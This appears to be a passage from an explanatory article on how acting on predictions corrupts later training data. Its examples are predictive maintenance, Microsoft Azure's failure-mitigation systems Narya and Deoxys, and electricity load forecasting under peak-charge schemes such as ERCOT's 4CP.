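The most direct remedy is to examine the removed parts. Mather points out in his Reliabilityweb article that once a component is out of service, engineers can safely test it to find out how much useful life it had left. He adds that a normal maintenance analysis would not call for this extra task.

Even a fallible inspection is far better than any of the three labelling conventions. Suppose inspectors examine all 80 removed bearings and correctly judge 90% of the 60 that would have failed and 90% of the 20 sound ones. They report 56 impending failures, of which 54 are correct and two are sound bearings. The estimated precision is 56 out of 80, or 70%, and the estimated recall is 56 out of 96, or 58%. The true values are 75% and 60%. A company that can't afford to inspect every part can inspect a random sample. However, an inspection can't easily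 establish when a part would have failed. A cracked bearing would have failed eventually, but the label depends on whether it would have failed this quarter. Some repairs, such as tightening a bolt or resetting a controller, also leave no part to examine.

A team can also change what the model predicts. Nowlan and Heap distinguish functional failures, which the operating crew usually notices, from potential failures, which maintenance crews find by inspection. A potential failure, such as a crack of a certain length, shows that a functional failure is imminent. If the label is "had a crack of 5 mm" instead of "broke", a later repair doesn't remove that label from the data.

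Modelling degradation goes further by predicting how a crack or surface wear grows over time. Every measurement before the repair is then useful, even if the part never fails. James Dolby's literature survey, an appendix to Nowlan and Heap's book, gives an example from American airlines, which inspected aircraft in phases in the late 1940s and 1950s. These inspections gave the regulator much more detailed information about how fast the aircraft deteriorated. The regulator then became more willing to let airlines maintain parts according to their condition rather than their age.

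Repairs still prevent a company from seeing how damage would have progressed to failure. A company that replaces every blade once its crack reaches 5 mm will learn how fast cracks grow to that length, but not whether blades break at 6 mm or at 20 mm, so it can't tell whether its limit is much too cautious. Complex equipment adds another difficulty because nobody measures the wear of every component. Miller and Dubrawski give the example of a log that records that an engine failed to start but not that a particular valve gasket ruptured. They write that when there are too few failure records for statistics, engineers mostly resort to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour. Without failures, however, it is hard to tell which unusual behaviour is dangerous.

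In run-to-failure tests, engineers collect the missing failure data by running a component, such as a bearing, on a test rig until it breaks. This works for single components, but Miller and Dubrawski say it is usually too expensive or infeasible for complex equipment. A test rig also applies a chosen load, whereas loads in the field vary widely. To save time, engineers often accelerate the wear, and must then assume that the results apply to slower wear in service. Dolby quotes a warning from 1965 that fatigue tests do not solve every problem in setting safe lifetimes, because they involve many assumptions, and a wrong one can lead to catastrophic failure.

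A company could instead leave a few flagged machines running without repairing them. If it chose eight at random from the 80, about six would fail, which again gives an estimated precision of 75%. This may be acceptable for conveyor belts, but not for aircraft engines.

### Estimating what maintenance does

Like the methods above, causal inference tries to estimate what would have happened to a machine without the repair. It does this from the records of similar machines that got more or less maintenance. *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a company that maintains industrial machines for a price fixed in advance. Before each contract begins, the company decides how often to carry out preventive maintenance. Too much wastes money, but too little leads to more failures and more overhauls, in which the company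 replaces large parts of the machine. The average costs, rescaled for confidentiality, were €73 for a preventive visit, €104 for a failure and €207 for an overhaul.

The company had more than 4,000 past contracts, but each one records the outcome for only the maintenance frequency used. The frequencies also weren't random. If experienced planners service fragile machines more often, heavily maintained machines may fail more in the raw data, and an ordinary model could estimate that maintenance is useless or even harmful.

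Vanderschueren and colleagues used a two-step method called SCIGAN. First, one neural network generates outcomes for the maintenance frequencies that a contract did not have, and a second network is trained to distinguish these from the observed outcome. Training continues until it no longer can. Second, the generated outcomes fill the gaps in the data, and a third network learns from the completed dataset how many failures and overhauls to expect at each frequency. For each machine, the company would choose the frequency with the lowest expected total cost.

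Nobody knows the true counterfactual outcomes, so Vanderschueren and colleagues kept the real machines and contracts but simulated the failures and overhauls with formulas. On test contracts, the SCIGAN schedules cost 7% more than the best possible ones. The excess was 11% for schedules from an ordinary neural network, which didn't correct for how planners had chosen the frequencies, and 24% for a single SCIGAN schedule used on every machine. Fitting the schedule to each machine therefore saved more money than correcting the bias did.

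A further test varied how strongly the maintenance frequency depended on machine type. When the frequency was random, the ordinary network predicted well. As the dependence grew towards the level in the company's real data, the ordinary network's predictions and schedules got worse, while SCIGAN's stayed stable.

These results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, which the simulation guaranteed. Its formulas used only characteristics given to the models, plus random noise, so no hidden factor could influence both maintenance and failures. More maintenance also always reduced failures in the simulation, whereas real maintenance can do damage. Dolby's survey cites a 1946 analysis of B-29 bomber engines in which overhauled engines had a significantly shorter average life than new ones.

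Outside a simulation, engineers cannot verify that there are no hidden factors. Vanderschueren and colleagues suggest asking the people who planned the maintenance whether the data include everything they considered. Their method also requires overlap, which means that every kind of machine had some chance of getting each level of maintenance. Engineers can check for overlap in the data.

A deployed model causes the most trouble for overlap, the requirement that similar machines are sometimes repaired and sometimes not. Human planners are inconsistent and occasionally leave a strongly vibrating machine alone, which provides a case to compare with the repaired ones. If a company instead repairs every machine above a risk threshold and none below it, the probability of repair is always one or zero, and no strongly vibrating machine remains unrepaired. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct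 for this because it gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to get the treatment they got, and there are no such cases. The records therefore become less useful for checking whether the model is right as the crew follows it more closely.

Causal methods also depend on accurate maintenance records. Mather describes a British utility whose maintenance system reported that crews completed 100% of their scheduled work, when the real figure was about 25%. The crews had judged most of the tasks inapplicable or counterproductive and skipped them. The skipped tasks could have shown what happens to equipment without maintenance, but an analyst using the official records would have counted the unmaintained machines as maintained and concluded that the maintenance made no difference.

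### Evidence from the field

There is good field evidence that failures are missing and records are poor. Miller and Dubrawski, and Karazian and colleagues, describe the scarcity of failures. Dolby's survey cites a 1973 study of US Army aircraft engines in which more than 40% of removals were for unknown reasons or for convenience. Nobody could correctly label such a removal as a prevented failure or a false alarm.

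The example of the 1,000 machines gives a reason to expect that retraining on these records would make a maintenance model worse. Vanderschueren and colleagues' simulation partly supports this, since an ordinary network produced worse schedules when trained on biased maintenance records. However, they trained each model once and did not feed its schedules back into the data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) makes the general argument, pointing out that a score's measured performance decays when the interventions it prompts succeed. None of this evidence is a measurement of a maintenance model getting worse in service.

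*Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) describes a system that could create such a loop. It is meant for dozens of organizations with thousands of computers each. A model predicts whether a computer will have a problem during a coming period so that experts can prevent it, and the training label is whether a failure occurred in that period. If an expert fixes a laptop in time, the label will be "no failure" unless the team records the intervention separately. Experts can also give the system explicit decision rules, which improved its predictions, according to the paper. An expert who knows that a failing disk is dangerous can state this as a rule even if no disk has failed since the warnings began. But the expert would have to know this from experience, which may also become rarer as the warnings improve.

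A company could measure the damage directly only by retraining a model on records from after its deployment and then testing it on flagged machines that nobody had repaired. This test is easier where there are many machines and a failure costs little, as in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where engineers have experimented with different responses to predicted server failures.

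## Microsoft Azure: predicting server failures while still observing some of them

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, where customers rent virtual machines. One physical server, which Azure's engineers call a node, runs virtual machines for several customers, so a crash can interrupt all of them. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which nodes will soon fail and chooses how to respond. Narya has run in Azure since June 2019.

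Before Narya, Azure responded to every predicted failure in the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the node and tried live migration, which copies a running virtual machine to another node with only a brief pause. It then waited seven days for customers to finish with the remaining machines, forcibly moved any that were left, and sent the node for repair.

The engineers couldn't tell how well this fixed response worked. Once Azure had emptied a node, they couldn't observe whether it would have crashed or whether a milder response would have spared customers the forced move, and they had no similar nodes treated differently for comparison. The response could also become harmful without anyone noticing. Levy and colleagues give the example of a processor slowing down, which can signal imminent failure. If an update later makes processors slow down to save energy, the same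 rule will flag healthy nodes, and Azure will disturb their customers unnecessarily.

Levy and colleagues also describe a node that Azure left alone. At 18:00 on 14 March, the system predicted a 70% chance that the node, which had 16 virtual machines, would fail. About 31 hours later it crashed, taking down 17 virtual machines, one of them added after the prediction. A restart failed, and 74 minutes after the crash Azure recreated the virtual machines on another node. Earlier action might have spared these customers the outage, but then nobody would have known that the prediction was right.

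### Random assignment, including doing nothing

Narya predicts failures using 51 expert-written rules and a machine-learning model whose predictions cover the next seven days. One rule might flag a node after two internal processor errors within 30 days. For each kind of predicted failure, engineers can set up an experiment with several candidate responses. These combine steps such as blocking new virtual machines, live migration, restarting the node's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, and sending the node for diagnosis. Another possible response is to do nothing, which Levy and colleagues use as the baseline for measuring the benefit of predicting failures and acting on them.

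In an A/B test, the simplest kind of experiment, each flagged node is equally likely to get any of the responses. If Azure left 100 flagged nodes alone and 60 failed, about 60 of another 100 that it treated would also have failed without treatment, however many failures were recorded among them. The untreated group lets Azure estimate this number, but not identify which treated nodes would have failed.

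Narya assigns each node one response for the whole A/B test, using a number computed from the node's ID and the experiment's name. Otherwise, it might leave a node with a failing disk alone on Monday and migrate its virtual machines on Thursday, and the results for migration would include the effects of Monday's inaction.

Narya observes the effects for 10 to 30 days, depending on the response. It uses the full 30 days when it steers new virtual machines away from a node for 15 days and then returns the node to normal use, because the node may fail after the return. The observation period starts when Narya makes the decision, even if the action begins later. Doing nothing takes effect immediately, but a migration may be delayed, and starting the period at the migration would miss any unrelated reboots during the delay. The score also includes interruptions on the nodes that receive the migrated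 virtual machines, since moving them can cause problems there.

### Thompson sampling with a minimum

An A/B test keeps giving many nodes the worse response until the difference is statistically significant. Narya's completed tests took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Narya can therefore instead use Thompson sampling, one of the bandit algorithms in Jiang and colleagues' recommender simulations. Thompson sampling chooses each response with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

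For each response, Narya represents uncertainty about the number of interruptions per node with a gamma distribution with shape 1 + the number of interruptions and rate 1 + the number of nodes. Suppose it has tried responses A and B on 100 nodes each, with 20 interruptions under A and 30 under B. The probability that A is better is then about 92%, so about 92% of the next nodes get A. If the counts were 200 and 300 on 1,000 nodes each, fewer than one in 100,000 of the next nodes would get B. Narya would effectively stop trying B, so its data would not show if B later became the better response.

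Levy and colleagues prevent this by giving observations less weight as they age, until they count for almost nothing after three months, and by letting engineers set a minimum probability for each response. They found that 10% exploration worked best when the system flagged fewer than 100 nodes a day, and 5% when it flagged more.

From January 2020, Narya ran an experiment on input/output timeouts that compared doing nothing with blocking new virtual machines, migrating the existing ones and later returning the node to use. At first, doing nothing seemed slightly better. In late March the other response became consistently better, and Thompson sampling switched to it. Levy and colleagues do not know what had changed in the system. If they had chosen in February to leave all these nodes alone, they would have had no nodes given the other response, and could not have seen that it had become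 better.

For every decision, Narya logs the response it chose and the probability of each option. Engineers can use the probability of the chosen response, called its propensity, to reweight past results and estimate how a different policy would have performed. Levy and colleagues used this method to estimate that Thompson sampling would have caused 14.4% fewer interruptions than the A/B tests running in February and March 2020.

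### The cost to customers

Leaving a failing node alone exposes customers to an outage that Azure might have prevented. In one experiment with a do-nothing group, a single node had 106 interruptions in April 2020 during cascading failures. But treating every flagged node also disrupts customers, because migration can fail and forced moves interrupt customers on healthy nodes.

Levy and colleagues limit the risk by forbidding certain responses for certain kinds of failure and by capping how many nodes Azure can block at once, which protects its spare capacity. Narya also follows Thompson sampling's recommendations only after it has collected a minimum number of observations. In simulations of one experiment without these safeguards, the algorithm settled on a single response in 27% of cases, sometimes the worst one. Levy and colleagues do not discuss whether customers knew that Azure was experimenting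 with their machines.

### What Narya achieved

According to Microsoft, Narya reduced interruptions in March 2020 by 26.2% compared with the old fixed policy. Using the best tested response in every experiment from the start would have reduced them by 35.4%. Levy and colleagues calculated both figures by comparing the results of each response with those of the original one and projecting the difference onto all the nodes. The figures cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, and Microsoft keeps the absolute numbers confidential. Because the baseline is the old response rather than no response, the 26.2% doesn't measure how much customers gain from failure prediction as a whole.

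Microsoft also reports a precision of 79.49% and a recall of 50.7%. A flagged host, meaning a node, counts as a hit in two cases:

- It failed, and diagnosis traced the failure to the suspected fault.
- Narya successfully mitigated the problem, and someone later confirmed the suspected fault.

This is like inspecting the bearings a crew has removed, but on a larger scale, and it also can't show when a node would have failed. The share of untreated nodes that failed would be a more direct check on precision, but Levy and colleagues do not report it.

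A prediction can also be accurate without being useful. The Windows event E11 signals a disk controller error. In past records, 85% of the nodes with this event and no other warning had failed within seven days, most of them within hours. In July 2019, Levy and colleagues started comparing the usual response of blocking, migration and diagnosis with doing nothing. They expected the usual response to help a lot, but the first results showed no significant benefit. Many nodes failed before their virtual machines could be moved, and on others the disk was already too damaged for migration.

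The benefit became significant only after months of testing. It came mostly from blocking new virtual machines from a node, which let short-lived ones already there finish and prevented repeated failures on the same node. By the end of the experiment in December, Levy and colleagues estimated savings of about 28% for this kind of failure. In a later experiment, Narya tried to restart the operating system on 51 nodes with the same error. None of the attempts succeeded, although earlier offline tests had looked promising.

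The July 2020 results show that the estimated savings can be wrong even when the assignment is random. After a firmware fix, one rule started flagging many more nodes, including some that were unlikely to fail soon. The old policy would have treated all of them aggressively and interrupted many customers, so Narya's estimated advantage over it jumped. Engineers would probably have corrected the old policy if they had still been using it, so Levy and colleagues published a lower estimate that assumes they did. This adjustment was needed because random assignment tested the old response only on nodes that Narya flagged, which left unknown which nodes a properly maintained old system would have flagged. The same firmware also fixed a driver problem that caused failures Narya had been good at preventing, so Narya's savings fell in July and August.

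### Prevented failures and the next predictor

Narya learns which response to choose from experiments, but a separate model predicts the failures, and Microsoft retrains that model regularly. Its positive labels are failures that affected customers and were later traced to hardware. If Azure empties a node before it crashes, no customer is affected, so the node gets no failure label. Levy and colleagues do not describe using the do-nothing groups to correct for these missing labels.

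In the Microsoft study *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) call a node an uncertain positive if the model predicted it would fail and Azure acted on the prediction, because nobody can then verify the prediction. In their illustration, the next model trains on all such nodes as if they had failed, even the false alarms, which follows the convention of counting every repair as a prevented failure.

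They report that accuracy in Azure may fall by about 9% after retraining. They also tested weekly retraining on more than 500,000 records collected from Azure nodes over 35 days. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, fell from 78.22% in the second week to 57.46% in the fifth. It also fell by about 14 and 8 percentage points on two public datasets of disk failures.

This is much closer to the missing field evidence than anything in industrial maintenance, but it is probably not a direct measurement of a live system. Researchers can't calculate an F1 score without knowing whether the flagged nodes would have failed, and Azure's records don't show that once it has acted. The tests were therefore probably replays of recorded data. Ordinary drift could also explain part of the decline. Li and colleagues argue against this because accuracy fell on all three datasets even though each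 model had just trained on the latest data. A stronger reason to blame the labels is that their method, Uptake, predicts better than the other update methods they tested, and it changes only the loss function, so that each uncertain positive counts as both a failure and a non-failure. On the Azure data, its F1 score was 69.33%, which they report as 5.13% better than the best alternative.

### Deoxys: learning without large randomized tests

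Some nodes stop responding despite the predictions. In *DEOXYS*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the system that Microsoft's cloud uses to choose between rebooting such a node and redeploying its virtual machines on another. They consider large randomized tests of the two actions impractical, because a random choice ignores the node's condition and could prolong outages for many customers. Deoxys instead learned from 20,218 past events in which an older policy had used hand-written rules to choose the action.

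The raw records can mislead because the old policy did not treat all nodes alike. Deoxys corrects for this with double machine learning. One model predicts downtime from a node's diagnostic signals, and another predicts which action the old policy would take. A third model relates the errors of the first to the errors of the second. Suppose that, among nodes with the same signals, the old policy redeployed 30%, which had an average downtime of 3 minutes, and rebooted the other 70%, which had an average of 13. The first model predicts 10 minutes of downtime, and the second predicts a 30% chance of redeployment. The average errors are −7 minutes and +0.7 for redeployed nodes, and +3 minutes and −0.3 for rebooted nodes. The action error is therefore 1 higher for redeployed nodes than for rebooted ones, and the downtime error is 10 minutes lower, so redeployment saves 10 minutes on this kind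 of node.

Like SCIGAN in the maintenance study, this method needs overlap and assumes there are no hidden factors. That assumption is more plausible here because software made the choice from signals that the system logged.

Overlap could shrink after deployment, because Deoxys retrains every week on the past month's events, which increasingly reflect its own choices. Zhang and colleagues report no harm from this, but they also describe no lasting source of random variation that would keep overlap from shrinking.

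Microsoft did randomize nodes when it tested Deoxys from February to June 2023. About half the nodes used Deoxys and half used the old policy. Microsoft reports that Deoxys reduced average downtime by 53% and interruptions by 49.5%. Two small, randomly chosen groups of nodes, one always rebooting and the other always redeploying, had 204 events in total. Average downtime was 63% lower under Deoxys than with constant rebooting, and 24% lower than with constant redeployment. These groups amount to a small randomized test of the two actions, which was feasible even though a large one was not. Constant redeployment also did better than the old policy, but it uses too much spare capacity to be a general solution.

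Deoxys acts after a node has stopped responding, so it has no prevented failures to label, and it can measure the downtime in every case. Its data still don't show which nodes would have recovered if Azure had waited longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a network problem can make a working node look unhealthy, and leave the question of when to act for future research.

### AFPD

Azure Failure Prediction & Detection (AFPD), which started operating in 2024, builds on Narya and combines prediction, mitigation and repair in one system. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a post by its developers Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes its use of A/B tests and contextual bandits. Contextual bandits take the circumstances of each case into account. Narya's simpler bandit did this only through separate experiments for different kinds of fault and hardware.

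Microsoft claims that AFPD has reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. Ozturk and colleagues give neither the baseline nor the method of comparison, so the figure can't be compared with Narya's 26.2%. They describe a response that blocks new virtual machines, moves the existing ones and sends the node for repair, much like the fixed policy that Narya replaced. They don't mention a do-nothing group, but technicians test a node after it leaves production to confirm the suspected fault.

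Under AFPD, Azure also asks customers to redeploy virtual machines that it can't migrate automatically, sometimes by a deadline. If a customer does so and the old node later crashes, the crash doesn't interrupt that virtual machine. Unless Microsoft links the redeployment to the warning, a count of interruptions will miss one that the prediction helped to prevent.

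## Electricity: load and price forecasts that change demand

Grid operators have to match generation to consumption second by second, because a power grid stores very little energy. To do this, they forecast the load, the total demand on the grid. The forecast for tomorrow determines which power stations run, and the forecast for the next ten years influences which lines and stations companies build. A typical model learns from past years how load depends on temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the number of customers. Its label is the metered load.

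That label changes when customers act on the forecast. If a factory shuts down because it expects a peak, the meters record a load that leaves out the factory's usual demand, much as Azure's records contain no crash for a node it emptied in time. But the meters still record most of the demand, and an operator who knows how much customers cut can add that amount back.

### Charges set by the system's peak

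Engineers size transmission lines for the hours of highest demand, so some grids charge customers according to their use in those hours. In Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid, identifies four coincident peaks (4CP), the 15-minute intervals with the highest total load in each month from June through September. A large customer's use in these four intervals determines its transmission charges for the following year. A factory that shut down for just those intervals, one hour in total, could run at full power for the rest of the year and pay almost nothing for transmission.

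In *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, Collins (2026) gave ERCOT's board an assessment by the consultants Charles River Associates, who conclude that 4CP is the strongest incentive to cut load in Texas. At the 2025 4CP rate of $68.55 per kilowatt per year, a customer that used 1 MW less in all four intervals would save $68,550, or about $17,000 per interval. Using 1 MW less for a quarter of an hour would save $50 at a wholesale price of $200 per megawatt-hour, and prices in the central zone exceeded $200 in only 0.5% of intervals in 2025.

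It applies directly to customers with a demand of about 700 kW or more. (The consultants wrote "700 kV", evidently a typo.) It also applies to municipal utilities and cooperatives, many of which run programmes to reduce their customers' use at likely peaks. Households in the rest of the state mostly pay for transmission by the kilowatt-hour, so they gain little by cutting their use at the peak.

Nobody can be sure which interval was the highest until the month is over, so customers need a forecast. Some make their own, and others buy one from their electricity retailer or a data company. Enverus (2025), which sells peak alerts, claims to have predicted all four peaks of summer 2025 a day ahead. That claim is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because daily alerts would also have caught all four.

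Customers reduce demand far more often than four times. ERCOT's survey for 2024 found 24 summer days with a reduction of at least 2,500 MW between 4 and 5 p.m. Reductions on those days averaged 3,509 MW, with a maximum of 4,949 MW. For comparison, the four peaks of 2025 ranged from 77,486 to 83,968 MW. The reductions are estimates because meters can't measure power that customers didn't use.

### How the peak moves

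Suppose load would reach 80 GW at 5 p.m. and 78 GW at 6 p.m. If customers cut 3 GW at 5 p.m. and resume using it an hour later, load at 5 p.m. falls to 77 GW and the day's peak moves to 6 p.m. The customers using that power again at 6 p.m. pay the peak charge they were trying to avoid. They can cut for longer, but then the peak may move to another day.

June 2024 may be an example. ERCOT (2024) listed the official peak dates in a filing with the state's regulator as 30 June, 1 July, 20 August and 20 September. The survey's 24 days include the last three dates and every weekday from 24 to 28 June, but not 30 June, which was a Sunday. Perhaps the cuts on those weekdays lowered their peaks below Sunday's, and fewer customers cut their use on Sunday because they didn't expect a weekend peak. The weather could also explain why the peak fell on Sunday. Distinguishing between these explanations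 would require knowing what the load would have been that week without the cuts.

Grid Status, a company that publishes grid data, argues in its post *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* that large customers who predict a peak can prevent it. Its post *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT's 4CP Program* adds that customers could once predict fairly well when a peak would occur from weather forecasts and day-ahead market results, but that the market's growing complexity has made this harder.

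Batteries also complicate the forecast. ERCOT's *4-CP Peak Determination* (2024), a notice to market participants, notes that the load ERCOT reports in real time includes the power wholesale batteries draw, while the 4CP calculation excludes it. Suppose the reported load is 79 GW at 4 p.m., including 2 GW of battery charging, and 78 GW at 5 p.m. with no charging. The 4CP calculation would count only 77 GW at 4 p.m., so the billable peak would be at 5 p.m. A customer who relied on the real-time figure would cut demand an hour too early, and a forecasting model trained on that figure would learn the wrong peak.

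### Ontario's five peaks

Ontario's Industrial Conservation Initiative, which began in 2011, applies the same idea to a different charge. The province guarantees many generators more than the market pays them and recovers the difference through the global adjustment. Participants are mostly industrial sites with demand above 1 MW. Each pays in proportion to its share of demand in the five highest peak hours of a year that runs from May to April, so a plant with 0.1% of the demand in those hours pays 0.1% of the global adjustment.

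The Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO) publishes a running list of the year's highest peaks alongside its demand forecast, and participants decide when to cut consumption. The IESO has estimated that they cut well over 1,000 MW on peak days, when Ontario's demand reaches roughly 22,000 to 24,000 MW. In a 2018 review, the Market Surveillance Panel of the province's energy regulator criticized the scheme for shifting costs to households and small businesses. Most of the global adjustment pays for contracts already signed, so when one customer avoids its share, the others pay more.

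In 2020, because of the pandemic, the provincial government let participants keep their shares from the previous year, which removed their reason to cut demand. That July, demand reached about 24,400 MW, the highest in seven years. Hot weather and people using air conditioning while working at home contributed, so the peak doesn't show how much load the scheme had been suppressing. The suspension still exposed a risk for forecasters, because their records from earlier summers included the effect of an incentive that the government could suspend within weeks.

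### An 80 GW afternoon

In a simplified example, demand on a grid reaches 80 GW every hot afternoon unless customers cut back. The operator publishes a warning when its model forecasts more than 78 GW, and customers respond by cutting 3 GW. After each hot afternoon, the operator retrains the model on that afternoon's measured load.

| Hot afternoon | Forecast (GW) | Warning | Measured load (GW) | Measured minus forecast (GW) |
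|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | yes | 77 | −3 |
| 2 | 77 | no | 80 | +3 |
| 3 | 80 | yes | 77 | −3 |
| 4 | 77 | no | 80 | +3 |

The first forecast correctly predicts that demand would be 80 GW without a warning, and the warning reduces it to 77 GW. The retrained model then forecasts 77 GW, so customers get no warning and demand returns to 80 GW. If the operator has only 79 GW of generation available, it has to disconnect customers on every second hot afternoon. The forecast errors average zero, so a team that checks only for bias would find nothing wrong.

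As with the vibrating machines in the maintenance example, keeping the older records changes only the timing of the warnings and forecast errors. If the forecast is the average of all hot afternoons so far, it eventually stays close to 78 GW, and the operator issues warnings on two out of three hot afternoons. On the third, demand is 2 GW higher than forecast.

### Adding the missing load back

Operators can avoid this by training on an estimate of the load that would have occurred without the cuts. In the example, they add 3 GW to the measured 77 GW, and the model keeps forecasting 80 GW. Planners call these corrections add-backs or reconstitution.

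PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., adds the estimated reductions from its demand-response programmes to the measured load before it fits its long-term forecast. It calls the result unrestricted load. ISO New England has also added such reductions back to its load history, a practice it calls reconstitution, and counted them as supply. This also prevents double counting in its capacity market, which pays companies to guarantee either generation or reductions in demand. If a company sold a reduction of 100 MW and past reductions had also lowered the load forecast by 100 MW, the operator would count the same 100 MW twice and buy too little capacity. ISO New England also adds back the estimated output of solar panels on customers' premises, which lowers measured load but not electricity use.

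The operator still needs two separate forecasts. It schedules tomorrow's power stations using the load it expects after the cuts, which is 77 GW in the example, but it must decide whether to issue a warning using the load it expects without them, which is 80 GW. If it compares 77 GW with the 78 GW threshold, it issues no warning, so the cuts don't happen and the load rises to 80 GW, even though the historical data is correct.

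To estimate a cut, the operator needs a baseline, an estimate of what the customers would have used. It subtracts their metered use from the baseline and adds the difference to the measured load. Their metered use cancels out, which leaves

reconstituted load = demand without cuts + (baseline − what the customers would have used).

Any error in the baseline therefore passes into the history in full. If the total baseline is 1 GW too low, the history in the example shows 79 GW and the warnings continue. If it is 2 GW too low, the history shows 78 GW, and a model trained on that afternoon would issue no warning. If the baseline is too high, the operator buys capacity it doesn't need and may also pay customers for reductions they didn't make.

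Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of customers, but shared errors do not. One of PJM's standard baselines takes a customer's last five comparable days, averages the four with the highest use, and adjusts the result for the customer's use shortly before the event. Without a good adjustment, this baseline is too low on the first very hot day after a mild week, because air conditioners run harder than on the earlier days. Operators also call for cuts on the hottest afternoons, so few records remain to correct the model's estimate of demand in extreme heat.

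Cuts that the operator doesn't know about also distort the baseline. Suppose a plant normally uses 50 MW but cut its use to 10 MW on two of the five days to avoid a peak charge. The four highest days are then 50, 50, 50 and 10 MW, and the baseline is 40 MW. When the operator later calls on the plant and its use falls to 10 MW, the operator records a cut of 30 MW instead of 40.

This can happen in PJM, where a customer's use at five peaks affects its capacity charges. If a factory cuts its use voluntarily to lower those charges, PJM has no registered reduction to add back. For some peak-shaving programmes outside its capacity market, PJM can lower the forecast directly if the programme commits to cutting a stated amount whenever heat and humidity pass a given level. The forecast then depends on a rule that planners can inspect, which is safer than having a model estimate the programme's effect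 from past loads.

### ERCOT's forecasts of the response

ERCOT also tries to predict what its large customers will do. Its long-term load forecast, the *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), includes about 3,700 MW of large flexible loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, which can switch their computers off quickly and lose only the income from mining. Based on their past behaviour, ERCOT assumes that in summer these loads fall to 50% of that total (about 1,850 MW) in the coincident-peak hours and to 15% (about 555 MW) a few hours later, when net load peaks. Net load is load minus wind and solar output, and it usually peaks in the evening as solar output fades.

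The evening figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey that Charles River Associates used. A drop to 15% would mean that these loads alone cut more than 3,100 MW, but the survey found an average cut of only 1,331 MW across all programmes in the net-peak hour. The mines have grown, and the survey may have missed some that cut demand on their own. Alternatively, "to 15%" may be a mistake for "by 15%".

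*ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes machine-learning models that ERCOT has developed to forecast the same loads up to a week ahead. The team trains the models at the beginning of each day. As of the presentation in June 2025, ERCOT had yet to add the forecast to its operators' tools.

Butler also describes a statistical model based on records from January 2023 to May 2025. It groups past hours by the margin between available generation and load, and measures how far the flexible loads fell in each group. A tight margin usually means high prices, which make mining unprofitable. Outside the summer, this explains much of the mines' behavior. But from June to September, they may switch off on a hot afternoon even when the margin is ample, because of 4CP.

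ERCOT therefore forecasts likely peak days separately. It combines the current month's load so far, the forecast for the next seven days, and the previous year's load scaled up for growth. If one of the coming days is among the 11 highest, ERCOT replaces its ordinary forecast for that day with the pattern from past days on which the mines responded strongly. Butler stresses that ERCOT is trying to predict when market participants expect the peak, which may not be when it occurs. If every mine wrongly expects a peak on Tuesday, load still falls that day because the mines cut their use.

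This can go wrong in the same way as the 80 GW example. Measured loads help determine which days are among the 11 highest, and the loads measured on past hot days already include the cuts. A day measured at 77 GW may rank below an uneventful day of 78 GW, although its demand would have been 80 GW without the cuts. Another problem arises if the mines use ERCOT's load forecast to decide when to switch off. Once the forecast includes their cuts, the expected peak looks lower, and some mines may keep running. Butler reports neither effect but notes that the method needs improvement and that the team wants to examine the days with large errors.

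Longer forecasts depend even more on such assumptions. ERCOT (2024) reported that energy use grew by 3.1% a year from 2014 to 2022 and forecast growth of 13.6% a year from 2024 to 2033, including new loads that customers had contracted or requested. Forecasters can learn little from past data on households and shops about how those new customers will behave when demand peaks.

### A change to the Texas rules

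Texas is reconsidering this incentive. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires the state's utility regulator to review how it allocates transmission costs and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's draft report, the staff object that 4CP ignores winter shortages, that its 15-minute interval is probably too narrow, and that some industrial customers can avoid the charge without reducing the costs they impose on the system. For example, a mine that switches off at every peak still needs lines large enough to supply it for the rest of the year.

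The staff add that 4CP used to bring cuts in demand when electricity was scarce, because summer peaks and high prices came together. With more solar power, high prices have moved towards the evening, when most of the cuts are over. In the 2024 survey, the cuts at the net load peak were less than half as large as those in the late afternoon.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication* (2026), which the commission considered in July, would replace the four summer peaks with one 30-minute peak in each month of the year. It would also charge very large customers for a minimum demand even if they draw no power at the peak. At the 2025 rate, avoiding one of the 12 peaks would save about $5,700 per megawatt, a third of what avoiding one of the four saves now. Customers without the minimum charge would also have to predict peaks in mild months.

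The proposal would also make ERCOT's records a poor guide to future summers. The assumption that flexible loads fall by half at the summer peak comes from years when they benefited from using less power then. If a minimum charge removes that benefit, much of the missing 1,850 MW could return, as 80 GW returns when the warnings stop. Some mines would still switch off when electricity is expensive, so planners can't add back the whole amount.

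### When devices follow the same price

A price forecast can also change demand. Suppose demand before any car charging is 40 GW at 1 a.m. and 38 GW at 3 a.m., so the price is lower at 3 a.m. Half a million electric cars each need an hour of charging at 7 kW, and their software picks the cheapest hour. They all charge at 3 a.m., adding 3.5 GW and raising demand to 41.5 GW, above the 40 GW at 1 a.m. If the next day's price forecast uses these figures, the cars all charge at 1 a.m. instead and raise demand at that hour to 43.5 GW. The following night they return to 3 a.m. Navigation apps risk the same alternation when they send every driver down the same empty road.

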